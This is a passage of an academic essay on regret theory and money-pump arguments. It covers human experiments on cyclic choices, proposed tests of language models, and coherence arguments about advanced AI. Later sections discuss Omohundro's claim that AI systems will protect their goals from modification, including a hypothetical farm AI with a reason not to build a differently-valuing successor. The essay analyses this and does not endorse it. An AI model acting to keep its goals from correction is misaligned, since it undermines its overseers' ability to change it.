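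Gustafsson's argument against the regretful agent has to rely on a premise he calls decision-tree separability. This premise closely resembles Hammond's fresh start, and she rejects both for the same reason.

### Outcomes that mention what she missed

Gustafsson uses a test much like Broome's to decide which outcomes to treat as different, and he also applies it to the man who is afraid of seeming a coward.

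The man's cycle includes a preference for mountaineering over the option of staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. No one can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative, so it seems that no trader could pump him. But on Gustafsson's view, the man may care about whether he is a coward rather than about the alternative itself. Someone could then offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. If he still preferred mountaineering, a trader could exploit the cycle.

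For regret, the result depends on what the agent minds about missing 15. If she minds only the misery, a trader could in principle offer her 6 along with a drug that causes the same misery, without ever offering 15. He would gain nothing by doing so, because she ranks combinations of money and misery transitively. If she minds the bare fact of having missed 15, he can't offer her that outcome without offering 15 at some point, so his money pump may be impossible. Gustafsson would then need a separate argument that it is irrational to care about such a fact.

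Gustafsson discusses a related case, an agent who dislikes being money pumped for its own sake. She would refuse to pay for A1 at the last swap of the simple pump, because she could have kept it for nothing. Gustafsson replies that she can no longer keep A1 for nothing, so the loss is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to refuse.

The reply seems right about the bare fact of a missed opportunity, which lies in the past. It doesn't seem right about the misery, because that is still to come and her next choice may affect how bad it is. Gustafsson himself makes a similar allowance for fairness when he counts getting something fairly and getting it unfairly as different outcomes in a case like the hospital's coin toss.

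### Three kinds of loss

A regretful agent may suffer a sure loss, accept a lower average payoff, or pay to avoid regret she would really feel. These three outcomes are often conflated in arguments about exploitation.

A sure loss leaves her worse off in every state than if she had refused every offer. A2 less 0.1 is a sure loss if she could have kept A2. Gustafsson insists on the comparison with refusing everything because people with good preferences can miss out on sure gains. Suppose a trader keeps offering you more money in an endless series, but takes it all back and charges you extra if you never stop. You have to stop somewhere, and the fact that you could always have had more by going on a little longer doesn't make it irrational to prefer more money to less.

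A lower average payoff is much easier to defend. If she swaps A1 for A3 once, at a fee of 0.6, her average payoff falls from 6 to 5.4. But she has a 40 per cent chance of getting 14.4 instead of 6, and she may think that chance is worth the lower average. Expected utility maximisers also accept lower averages, for example when they buy insurance.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit concede that regret has this kind of cost even when no one can use the agent as a money pump. In their example, someone prefers a gain of $800 on shares she has just bought to a gain of $900 on a portfolio she hasn't touched for months, because she can congratulate herself on the purchase. She also prefers the $900 to a gain of $1,000 on shares she still holds after selling half her shares the day before, because she regrets the sale. But she prefers the $1,000 to the $800, because the extra $200 outweighs the regret. They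 suggest that people who can train themselves to be less swayed by regret may end up with more money.

Another of Gustafsson's pumps produces a result weaker than a sure loss but stronger than a lower average. It was designed to exploit agents who refuse, where they can, to start a course of action that might end in something they would not have chosen directly. Suppose the trader gives the pairwise agent A1, A2 or A3 at random, with equal chances. She knows that he will then offer to swap it for the act she prefers to it, for 0.4, and that she will accept. Beforehand, he offers to go away if she pays him 0.2.

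Gustafsson argues that such an agent should pay the 0.2. If she doesn't, she will have the same one-in-three chance of each act as before, less 0.4. But the pairwise agent refuses, because whichever act she gets, she would rather pay 0.4 and swap than pay 0.2 and keep it. She is not certain to lose, because if she gets A1, swaps it for A3 and state 3 occurs, she has 14.6 instead of 6.

We can fault her here only if we assume the equivalence axiom, which regret theory rejects. Anyone who accepts the axiom will think she has wasted 0.4, but the money pump gives her no new reason to accept it.

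Paying to avoid a feeling can look like a sure loss to someone who counts only goods and money. Sarver's diner, with K set at 1, values beef at 3 when it is the only dish and at 2 when she has turned down chicken. A waiter who threatened to add chicken to the menu could get her to pay 0.5 to stop him. She would have had the same beef without paying, so she is 0.5 poorer whichever dish she turns out to prefer. But she is better off by her own valuation, because the evening is worth 2.5 to her instead of 2.

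The waiter is exploiting her, and he may do it again tomorrow night, but he could do this even if her preferences were consistent. An expected utility maximiser who hates noise will pay her neighbour to put away his trumpet, and he can take it out again the next day to get another payment.

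## What experiments show about people and language models

People feel regret, but we need experiments to find out whether they choose as Loomes and Sugden's formula predicts. The formula makes two predictions that expected utility theory rules out. First, a choice between two bets will depend on which of their prizes fall in the same state. Second, choices among three bets will sometimes form a cycle, and the convexity of Q determines its direction.

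In an experiment published in 1988, Graham Loomes changed only how the payoffs lined up across the states. The sum of money that made people indifferent rose from £17.52 to £22.58, although the equivalence axiom implies that it should have stayed the same.

### Cycles in the predicted direction

Preference reversals had looked like evidence of cycles for some time. But people in those experiments both chose between two bets and priced each one, and they may think differently when pricing than when choosing. In *Preference Reversal*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989) avoided this problem by asking only for choices, and still reproduced the phenomenon.

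Asking people to price bets had another weakness. Experimenters usually asked a person for the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, then made a random offer, which she had to accept if it was at least that high. An expected utility maximiser does best by naming the bet's true value to her. But the economists Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that someone who violates independence may do better by naming a different price, even if her preferences are transitive.

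Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, therefore gave 200 people nothing but choices between pairs of bets. They built most of the questions from ten sets of three bets, including this one:

| Bet | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £18 bet | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| The £8 bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| The sure £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |

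A regret-averse person may choose in a cycle, taking the £8 bet over the £18 bet, the sure £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over the sure £4. She can't make the opposite choice in all three pairs, whatever her utilities are. The agent with Q(d) = d + d|d| cycles if, for example, her choiceless utilities for £0, £4, £8 and £18 are 0, 4, 7 and 11. If they are 0, 4, 8 and 18, she ranks the £18 bet first and the sure £4 last, so she doesn't cycle. Regret theory therefore permits a cycle here without predicting that everyone will show one.

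Each person answered twenty questions, fifteen of them from five sets of bets, and picked a sealed envelope with a numbered ticket inside. At the end she rolled a twenty-sided die to select the question that counted, then opened the envelope to see what she had won. She could read all the questions before answering any, and could go back and change her answers to make them consistent.

The 200 people made 1,000 sets of three choices. Of these sets, 169 formed a cycle in the direction regret theory predicts, 35 formed the opposite cycle, and the other 796 fitted a ranking. The predicted cycle was more common than the opposite one for all ten sets of bets, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. Ninety-eight people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

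### Splitting an event

The experimenters showed people the bets in columns, and the number of columns varied between questions. When people chose between the £8 bet and the £18 bet, the £8 appeared in two columns, for tickets 1 to 30 and 31 to 60. When they chose between the £8 bet and a sure £4, the £8 appeared in a single column for tickets 1 to 60. If people give more weight to a prize that they see twice, the £8 bet will look better in the first choice than in the second. The £18 bet has a similar problem, because its £0 appeared in two columns against the £8 bet and in one against the sure £4.

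Both differences make the cycle that regret theory predicts more likely, even if people don't compare what the two bets pay on the same ticket. Economists call this an event-splitting effect.

Chris Starmer and Sugden tested splitting and alignment separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993). They concluded that splitting largely explained the alignment effects in earlier experiments. Loewenfeld and Zheng report in *Salience or event-splitting* (2024) that the effects of alignment were much weaker and not statistically significant once Starmer and Sugden controlled for splitting. Steven Humphrey reached the same conclusion in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (1995), both for people with complete information and for people without it. Large shifts like the one from £17.52 to £22.58 are therefore poor evidence of regret unless both versions of the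 display split the same events.

Event splitting can strongly affect people's choices. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) tested it on 400 people online. Showing the state that favoured the safer of two bets as two columns instead of one raised the share of people choosing that bet by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split event to the far right of the display reduced the effect by about 9 points.

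Regret theory predicts none of this, since splitting a column doesn't change what either bet pays on any ticket. Guhling and Römeis were testing sensitivity to how a choice is described, not regret. The patient who reacts differently to a survival rate and a death rate shows the same sensitivity.

### What was left in 1998

Starmer and Sugden ran four more experiments on cyclical choices, reported in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998). They found the same lopsided cycles when they repeated the original experiments, and concluded that event splitting did not cause them. Cycles were more frequent and more lopsided when people saw the bets in shared columns than when they saw each bet described separately.

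*Non-transitive Choice* (Humphrey, 1998) reports how often people's choices formed cycles for bets with prizes of £18, £8 and £4. With the original display, 12.2 per cent of people showed the predicted cycle and 2.2 per cent showed the opposite cycle. When every prize appeared in the same number of columns throughout, the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 per cent. With separate descriptions, the predicted cycle fell to around 9 per cent.

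Regret theory explains cycles and alignment effects by the same comparisons within a state, so it is odd that cycles survived these controls when alignment effects mostly did not. Fishburn's theory allows for cycles without alignment effects, because his agent compares bets as if they used separate draws. With utilities of 0, 4, 7 and 11, our agent would cycle over these three bets even if each had its own draw. But Fishburn's theory doesn't explain why shared columns produced more cycles than separate descriptions. Regret theory can explain that if the columns make it easier to notice what the other bet would have paid.

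Humphrey doubted that the 1998 experiments had ruled out an effect of splitting. Starmer and Sugden gave different displays to different groups. One question was identical in two of the displays, but the two groups answered it differently. Humphrey therefore suspected that the groups had different attitudes to risk, which could have hidden an effect of splitting.

He therefore had 80 people answer every version of each question on a computer, with the bets shown in separate strips. He used three sets of prizes and split the events in three ways for each. The resulting 720 sets of choices contained 90 predicted cycles and 7 in the opposite direction. Some versions shared questions, so the 720 sets are not all independent. Equal splitting significantly changed the frequency of predicted cycles in only one comparison, where it reduced them from 14 people in 80 to 6.

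Humphrey also found evidence against two simpler explanations of the cycles. They appeared even in a set with no sure prize, which suggests they did not arise just because people were drawn to the sure £4 and gave it up only for the biggest prize. Raising every prize by 75 per cent reduced the total number of cycles in both directions only from 34 to 31, which suggests they were not due to carelessness over low stakes. He concluded that regret theory combined with an effect of the display fitted his results best.

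### How mistakes produce cycles

Other researchers had found cycles mostly in the direction that regret theory rules out. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found cycles in both directions in a single sample of participants. A convex Q can explain only one direction, so at least some cycles must have another cause.

The cause might be simple mistakes. In 1991, Loomes and colleagues argued that random error should produce both cycles equally often, so a lopsided pattern would have to reflect people's preferences. Their argument holds for someone who is indifferent among the three bets, but if someone ranks them, random error can produce one cycle more often than the other.

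Suppose that everyone ranks the sure £4 first, the £8 bet second and the £18 bet last, which was the most common pattern of answers for these bets. Suppose also that each person gives the wrong answer to one question in five, at random. A single mistake, in the choice between the £18 bet and the sure £4, produces the cycle that regret theory predicts. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes, one in each of the other questions. The expected frequencies are

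0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 per cent for the predicted cycle, and

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent for the opposite cycle.

These are close to the 1998 figures of 12.2 and 2.2 per cent, although everyone in the example has transitive preferences.

Mistakes of this kind can't explain everything in the 1991 data. In one set of bets, 28 people in 100 showed the predicted cycle and only one showed the opposite. If a person with a ranking is equally likely to make a mistake in each of the three questions, her chance of showing a particular cycle is at most 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Mistakes alone could produce 28 per cent only if one question were much harder than the others, which is possible because people make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent.

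Asking the same question twice gives some idea of how often people make mistakes. If a person's chance of a mistake is e each time, she contradicts herself with probability 2e(1 − e). If she has a ranking, her chance of a cycle in one direction or the other is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is exactly half as large. So if people contradict themselves on 20 per cent of repeated questions, we should expect cycles in 10 per cent of sets from mistakes alone. The 1991 experiment produced cycles in 20.4 per cent of sets. To explain all of them by equally likely mistakes, we would have to suppose that people would contradict themselves on about 41 per cent of repeated questions, which is not far from tossing a coin.

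Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, tested two models that predict cycles in the opposite direction from those predicted by regret theory. After allowing for participants' mistakes, they found that transitive models could account for their data.

### A test made to measure

An experiment that gives everyone the same bets can also miss people whose preferences are cyclic. Our agent's preferences over the £18, £8 and £4 bets are cyclic with some utilities but not with others, and the experimenter doesn't know whose utilities would produce a cycle.

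Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, solved this problem by measuring each person's utilities before choosing the bets. They recruited 54 students in Rotterdam and began with a bet that paid €20 with a one-in-three chance and €16 otherwise. They then offered a second bet that paid a larger amount with the same chance but only €11 otherwise, and adjusted the larger amount until the student was indifferent between the two bets. To find the next amount, they replaced the €20 in the first bet with the amount they had just found and repeated the procedure. The steps between successive amounts are equally valuable to the student, because each makes up for the same €5 loss when the one-in-three chance doesn't come up. On average, the amounts were about €20, €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90.

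Numbering these amounts from 0 to 5, we can write one of their fourteen tests as follows, with three equally likely states:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 4 |

F is two steps ahead of G in one state and one step behind in each of the other two. The same is true of G compared with H, and of H compared with F. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent among the three. But anyone with a convex Q gives a two-step lead more than twice the weight of a one-step lead, so she prefers F to G, G to H and H to F. The test works for every regret-averse person, however she values money. All the questions showed three columns, which Baillon and colleagues never split or combined.

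If regret theory were right, this design should have produced far more cycles than the earlier experiments. It produced fewer. The rate ranged from 5.6 to 18.6 per cent across tests and averaged about 10 per cent. Cycles in the predicted direction were not generally more common than cycles in the opposite direction. Fifteen students cycled only in the predicted direction, 12 only in the opposite direction and 6 in both, while 18 never cycled.

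When Baillon and colleagues repeated some of these questions, the students gave a different answer 27 per cent of the time. By the rule above, mistakes alone should have produced cycles in about 13.5 per cent of sets, more than the students showed. Using a more careful model that allowed some questions to be more error-prone than others, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences were transitive.

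They also measured how convex each student's Q was. Most students had a convex Q, but students with a more convex Q did not show more of the predicted cycles. Among the ten students whose Q was clearly not linear, the predicted cycles did become more common as convexity increased, but none of them showed more than three cycles in fourteen tests, when the theory predicted a cycle in every test.

One explanation is that regret didn't cause the measured convexity. The same answers fit prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and score each bet separately. An experimenter will read those answers as a convex Q or as distorted probabilities, depending on which theory they assume. Only regret theory allows a cycle among F, G and H, because a person who scores bets one at a time can't have one. Prospect theory predicted 55.9 per cent of the students'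 choices in these tests, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, and the regret model predicted 49.6 per cent.

The experiment had 54 students, so it could easily have missed a small number of people with truly cyclic preferences. Its results would be much harder to explain if most people with a convex Q chose as regret theory predicts.

### Alignment again

Interest in alignment revived with salience theory, the theory that people pay most attention to states where the two payoffs contrast sharply. It explains choices by attention instead of regret but makes similar predictions. As Loewenfeld and Zheng explain, Loomes and Sugden's theory is a special case of salience theory for choices between two options, so an experiment on alignment can test both.

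Our regretful agent took the safe option in Allais's first choice and the risky option in the second only if the options in the second choice were separate lotteries. Salience theory predicts the same pattern, and experimenters who used Allais's choices in several recent experiments reported that people chose this way.

But their displays changed along with the alignment. When both options in the second choice depend on one ticket, three columns are enough to show them. Separate lotteries need at least four, because there are more combinations of results. The risky option's top prize then appears in two columns instead of one, and so does the safe option's lowest prize. If people give more weight to what they see more often, the risky option will look better and the safe one worse, which regret and salience theory also predict.

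Loewenfeld and Zheng showed one group of people displays like these. For another group, they used five columns whether or not the lotteries were separate, and arranged them so that each option showed each of its payoffs equally often in both versions. They also tested pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance, where one has a rare good result and the other a rare bad one. They found no consistent effect of alignment in either setting after controlling for splitting.

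This is stronger evidence against regret theory than the shortage of cycles. A person with a convex Q might not cycle over a given set of bets, but a change in alignment should affect her choices whenever it changes the weighted sum by enough. People may still anticipate regret. These experiments test a formula for choices between bets, usually with modest prizes, and none measures what people expect to feel. Someone may turn down a job because she expects to regret taking it, yet choose between two lottery tickets without comparing them column by column.

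### Coherence in language models

Researchers can put similar questions to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked whether these models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that affect their decisions. They tested whether the preferences a model stated across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function, and whether that function follows the expected utility formula. They report that more capable models appear to be more coherent.

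A simple way to fit a utility function to choices that vary from one attempt to the next is to assume that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)),

where μ is the utility we want to estimate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model picks x over y 84 per cent of the time, x is about one unit better than y. If it also picks y over z 84 per cent of the time, x should be two units better than z, and the model should pick x over z about 98 per cent of the time. The closer its answers come to predictions like this, the better the utility function fits. If it picks z over x most of the time, no choice of μ can account for all three results.

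A good fit is weak evidence about regret, because an agent as regretful as the one with the three-act cycle could also produce one. If x and y are certain outcomes, she prefers x whenever C(x) is greater than C(y), since Q is positive whenever its argument is. Her choices among certain outcomes are therefore transitive, however strong her regret.

Some lotteries also wouldn't distinguish her from an expected utility maximiser. If C(x) = x for both agents, both are indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. She is indifferent because each option has an equal chance of beating the other by 5. The two agents differ when the chances are uneven. She values a 40 per cent chance of 15 at about 6.7, while the expected utility maximiser values it at 6. A gap of that size would be easy to miss in noisy answers. *Utility Engineering* is a study of coherence, and a finding that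 a model's preferences are coherent is not evidence that regret doesn't affect its choices.

Coherent answers may not reflect a model's values. If a model always picks the first option, and every question lists the outcomes in alphabetical order, its answers will form a perfect ranking with the alphabetically first outcome at the top. Asking each question in both orders would reveal the problem, because the model would then pick each outcome in a pair exactly half the time. A model might also have one consistent ranking of medical treatments when they are described by survival rates and a different one when the same treatments are described by death rates. Each ranking would fit a utility function, but the model would not have a single stable utility function.

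### How to test a model for regret

The experiments on people suggest a test that isolates regret. One could offer a model two bets on four equally likely tickets, X = (3, 2, 1, 0) and Y = (0, 3, 2, 1), where the numbers stand for prizes of equally spaced value. Both bets give each prize on exactly one ticket, so event splitting can't favour either. Shuffling the columns and swapping the order of the bets would control for any tendency to give more weight to what comes first. A model that considers only prizes and their probabilities would then pick X about half the time, while a model with a convex Q would pick it more often.

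An experiment needs about 200 independent questions to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 60 per cent from a rate of 50 per cent. Repeating one prompt 200 times is not enough, because the model may respond unusually to the particular numbers in that prompt. Varying the prizes and settings also helps, because the model may have been trained on reports of the published experiments and learned what people chose in them.

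If the model preferred X, it would be choosing as regret theory predicts, but we couldn't conclude that it expects to feel anything. The people in the 1991 experiment played for money and could see from their ticket what the other bet would have paid. A model answering a hypothetical question wins no money and never finds out what the bet it turned down would have paid. It might choose X because it learned from human writing to compare outcomes in this way.

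These pairwise questions don't test whether adding a third option changes a model's choice between the first two. A questioner could test this with the earlier minimax regret example, in which the options have utilities a = (0, 10) and b = (8, 4) across two states. A regret minimiser chooses b from these two, but switches to a when c = (−5, 15) is also available. A model might make the same switch merely because the list is longer, so the switch alone would be evidence only of some form of menu dependence.

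Changing c would help to separate the two explanations. If c pays 9 instead of 15 in the second state, it is no longer the best option in any state, and a regret minimiser goes back to b. She also chooses b if c is (15, −5), because c then makes a look worse in the first state. A model that switches only because the list is longer should choose a in every version, since the list always has three options.

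## From coherence axioms to an AI with one utility function

Tests like these can only give us evidence about existing models. Some writers on AI safety have tried to use what they call a coherence argument to predict the choices of far more capable systems. They start from the money pump and conclude that any sufficiently capable AI will act on one utility function.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro (2008) held that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and protect those functions from modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky later explained why good decisions should imply a utility function at all, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). We can combine their reasoning in four steps:

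1. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. It ends up with less of something it values than it could have had, and no more of anything else.
2. A sufficiently capable AI does not follow dominated strategies.
3. It therefore satisfies the axioms, and acts as if maximising the expected value of one utility function.
4. It will try to keep that function as it is.

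Yudkowsky's own argument is more cautious than this summary. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He claims that if we can't see a powerful AI wasting things it values, it will look to us as if it had coherent preferences.

### Losing by one's own standards

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have been better off not trading, however much she likes oranges. No single exchange rate between the two fruits fits all her trades. Yudkowsky concludes that we can describe anyone who avoids such waste as valuing things at consistent rates.

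He treats probabilities in a similar way. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. She will give up an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because she values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She is then certain to lose a fifth of an apple, whichever way the coin lands.

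His example for independence adapts Allais's choices. A switch is set to A, and someone is about to toss a coin. On heads, the player gets nothing. On tails, she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. If she has Allais's preferences, she pays a penny to move the switch to B before the toss, when neither prize is certain. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back, because A now gives her $1 million for certain.

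Loomes and Sugden's agent keeps both her pennies. States in which two acts pay the same don't affect her choice between them, so she has the same preference before the toss and after the coin lands tails. A trader can take money from her only by using a cycle or a changing menu, as in the pumps described earlier.

Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing regret when he considers people who say they value the feeling of certainty. He grants that the feeling is worth something, although he thinks values attached to probabilities don't fit the expected utility formula. But he doubts that one minute of comfort before a draw is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. Regret is harder to dismiss this way because it comes after the draw and may last for years. It also depends on what the person got and what she missed, so the formula can accommodate it if we describe outcomes finely enough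 to include both.

### What the theorems prove

The argument needs a result of the kind described in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any consistent global preference ordering must be following dominated strategies. Critics have objected that no standard theorem shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern connect axioms about preferences with the expected utility formula, but neither theorem is about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but this restricts her beliefs and not her preferences.

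Yudkowsky says his examples are not proofs, and suggests that the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, Wald showed that any rule for acting on observations either maximises expected utility for some probabilities or is worse than a rule that does. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

There is also no known money pump for continuity. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of disaster may be spending her money badly, but she isn't certain to end up worse off.

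Defenders can prove a narrower result about an AI that has a fixed price for moving from any situation to any other and never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it can't also be willing to move from z back to x for free. The pairwise agent would lose money on a round trip, paying a total of about 2.18 for her three swaps.

But the full-menu agent has no fixed price for swapping A2 for A1. She would pay for the swap if A3 had never been available, but she refuses it even when it is free if she has just turned down A3. The theorem doesn't apply to her because it assumes that the price of a swap depends only on the two situations, which rules out menu dependence.

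Much of the criticism concerns completeness. Jane couldn't choose between a gamble and either £10 or £10.01. An AI with the same gap in its preferences could swap £10.01 for the gamble, then swap the gamble for £10, and lose a penny. It can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it plans ahead, this policy never makes it act against them. It can therefore avoid the loss without a utility function.

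The agent with the three-act cycle can't use this policy. Suppose she has swapped A1 for A3 and A3 for A2, and must now keep A2 or go back to A1. The policy forbids keeping A2 because she has turned down A1, which she prefers to A2, and it forbids going back to A1 because she has turned down A3, which she prefers to A1. Counting forgone options protects her in another way, by changing how she values the remaining acts.

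Defenders have accepted most of these facts about the theorems. One reply is that an English summary can't list every assumption of a theorem, and that the larger gap in the argument is its assumption that an AI will have preferences or goals at all.

### An AI that minds missed profits

Suppose that an AI does have goals, and that it decides which crop a farm will plant. A dry year and a wet year are equally likely, and the profits in thousands of dollars are as follows:

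| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Barley | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Rice | −5 | 15 | 5 |

The AI dislikes missing out on profit. It values a result at the profit minus a tenth of the square of the shortfall, which is how much more the best available crop would have earned that year. If the shed holds only beans and barley, barley is worth 4.2 to the AI and beans 1.8, so it plants barley. If the shed also holds rice, beans are worth 0.55, barley −0.05 and rice −3.45, so it plants beans.

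If we describe outcomes by profit alone, the AI violates contraction consistency. Whether it loses money as a result depends on how it plans. If it ignores forgone options, a dealer can use the earlier pump without a cycle. The dealer offers rice now and barley later, and the AI ends up paying $200 for beans it could have kept for free. If it keeps comparing its crops with rice, it refuses every offer and plants the beans.

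A capable AI would presumably find a way to avoid paying the dealer. It could stop minding missed profits, or it could keep taking rice into account after rice is no longer available. Only the first solution would leave it with a utility function over profits, and the coherence argument gives it no reason to prefer that solution.

If we describe each outcome as a profit together with the profit missed, the AI satisfies the axioms. It has a single, unchanging utility function and maximises expected utility every time it plants, as the coherence argument concludes. But this conclusion is less informative than it sounds. Someone who has watched the AI choose barley over beans can't tell what it will plant when rice is also available, unless she knows how much weight it gives to missed profits.

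The choice of description also affects what we should expect the AI to do with more resources. An AI that cares only about profit never minds having more kinds of seed, because it can ignore the ones it doesn't want. But the AI on our farm expects 6 if the shed holds only barley, and 4.2 if it also holds beans. If, like Sarver's diner, it minds only the options left when it makes its choice, it would pay up to $1,800 to have someone take the beans away before it plants. This preference doesn't make the AI safe, because it might also destroy the beans by burning them.

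### What would secure coarse outcomes

The argument can exclude missed profits only with a premise about what the AI cares about, and Yudkowsky's examples contain such premises. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver for a five-year-old or use the money to save other lives. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, and notes that the theorem needs this supposition. Robert must then behave as if he put a consistent price on a life. But if he also minded turning a child away, spending that looked wasteful might be exactly what he wanted. Yudkowsky accepts that logic can't settle this, and that a person may prefer some particular apples to others.

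For an AI, the natural premise is that it cares only about states of the world. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) describes such an AI as maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". But a complete description of the farm after the harvest includes the AI's records of which seeds it could choose from. An AI that cared about those records could care about what it missed while still caring only about states. To rule this out, we also have to assume that the records don't matter to it.

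This is a reasonable assumption about some systems. If engineers write a planner that counts only profit, missed profit has no effect on its choices. We can't assume the same of every AI without feelings. A lack of feelings would only show that the AI isn't trying to avoid misery, and its training could still have left it with a tendency to avoid large shortfalls. When we asked whether letting regret count was rational, it mattered a good deal whether the regret would hurt. But to predict what an AI will do, we only need to know whether it has this tendency, whether or not the tendency is rational.

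DragonGod doubts that training normally produces a fixed utility function over states, and favours the view that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, which reinforcement strengthens or weakens. As evidence, DragonGod notes that mammals value play and friendship for their own sake, though evolution favoured these only because they helped animals to survive and reproduce. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation, and the example is better evidence of what animals value than of whether their values depend on the options available. A reply to the post points out that an AI with changeable values could, without changing itself, build another AI that maximises a fixed utility function.

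We may not want every AI to care only about final states. If a hospital's AI cared only about whether Ann or Bob got the kidney, it would have no reason to toss a coin between them. An AI that asks permission before acting has to distinguish a result it reached with permission from the same result reached without it.

Even describing outcomes coarsely would not be enough to show that the AI must lose money. Suppose the AI on the farm cares only about profit but has no idea how likely a wet year is. It might use minimax regret as a cautious way to choose, and it would still switch from barley to beans when rice became an option. But if it always compared its plans with everything it could have planted at the start, no dealer could make it pay for beans it already had. We also have to assume that it ignores forgone options, which is Hammond's fresh-start premise.

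Some programs satisfy that premise automatically, such as a chess program that receives only the current position and so can't take account of moves it rejected earlier. An AI agent that keeps a log of its work, however, can look up the options it rejected.

With both premises, the money pump works against an AI whose choices depend on the menu. But these premises already assume that neither what the AI missed nor how the choice arose affects what it chooses, so the only context dependence left for the pump to rule out is dependence on the current menu.

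### Pressure to reform

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected more generally that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about how an AI will behave from the fact that it maximises one. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises utility in the same empty sense as the earlier agent who chose by alphabetical order. Since some behaviour is harmless, maximising utility in this broad sense can't by itself make an AI dangerous.

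Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules nothing out. She also distinguishes being coherent from merely looking coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences may change its behaviour when it resolves the conflict, even if an outsider could have invented a utility function that fit its earlier behaviour.

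In another of her examples, Assistant-Bot buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for no more than you could have had for $5. If the bot's goals include both a good membership and more money for you, it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Grace suggests three sources of pressure toward coherence: the agent may change itself, its makers or a selection process may change it, or more coherent rivals may do better.

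She expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self, but with less internal conflict. If the agent used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve rather than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. It will also pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less.

If she is right, the pairwise agent would probably not fix its problem by giving up regret. It loses money because it ignores the acts it has turned down, so the smallest fix is to start taking them into account. It would then become the full-menu agent, which can't be money-pumped but still makes menu-dependent choices.

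Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their goals supports the same conclusion. If the AI on the farm wrote down its present goals as a utility function, that function would include the penalty for missed profits. A successor that cared only about profit would plant barley when all three crops were available. The present AI values that choice at −0.05 and beans at 0.55, so it has a reason not to build that successor.

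It is also unclear how often an agent will reform itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives conditions for this: the agent has to notice the flaw, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with circular preferences might not treat the loss as a reason to change, because it lost the money through swaps that it liked and could conclude that losing the money was good. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

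An AI that already counts forgone options as part of an outcome is under no such internal pressure. Grace accepts this about an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, because its preferences are unusual but consistent. The same reasoning applies to an AI that values "beans when rice was available" differently from beans when there was no rice.

The AI's makers may still want to change it. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and then your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together, you and the AI could have done better. A farmer who cares only about profit has the same kind of complaint about an AI that plants beans when barley would earn $1,000 more on average.

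### What training and competition reward

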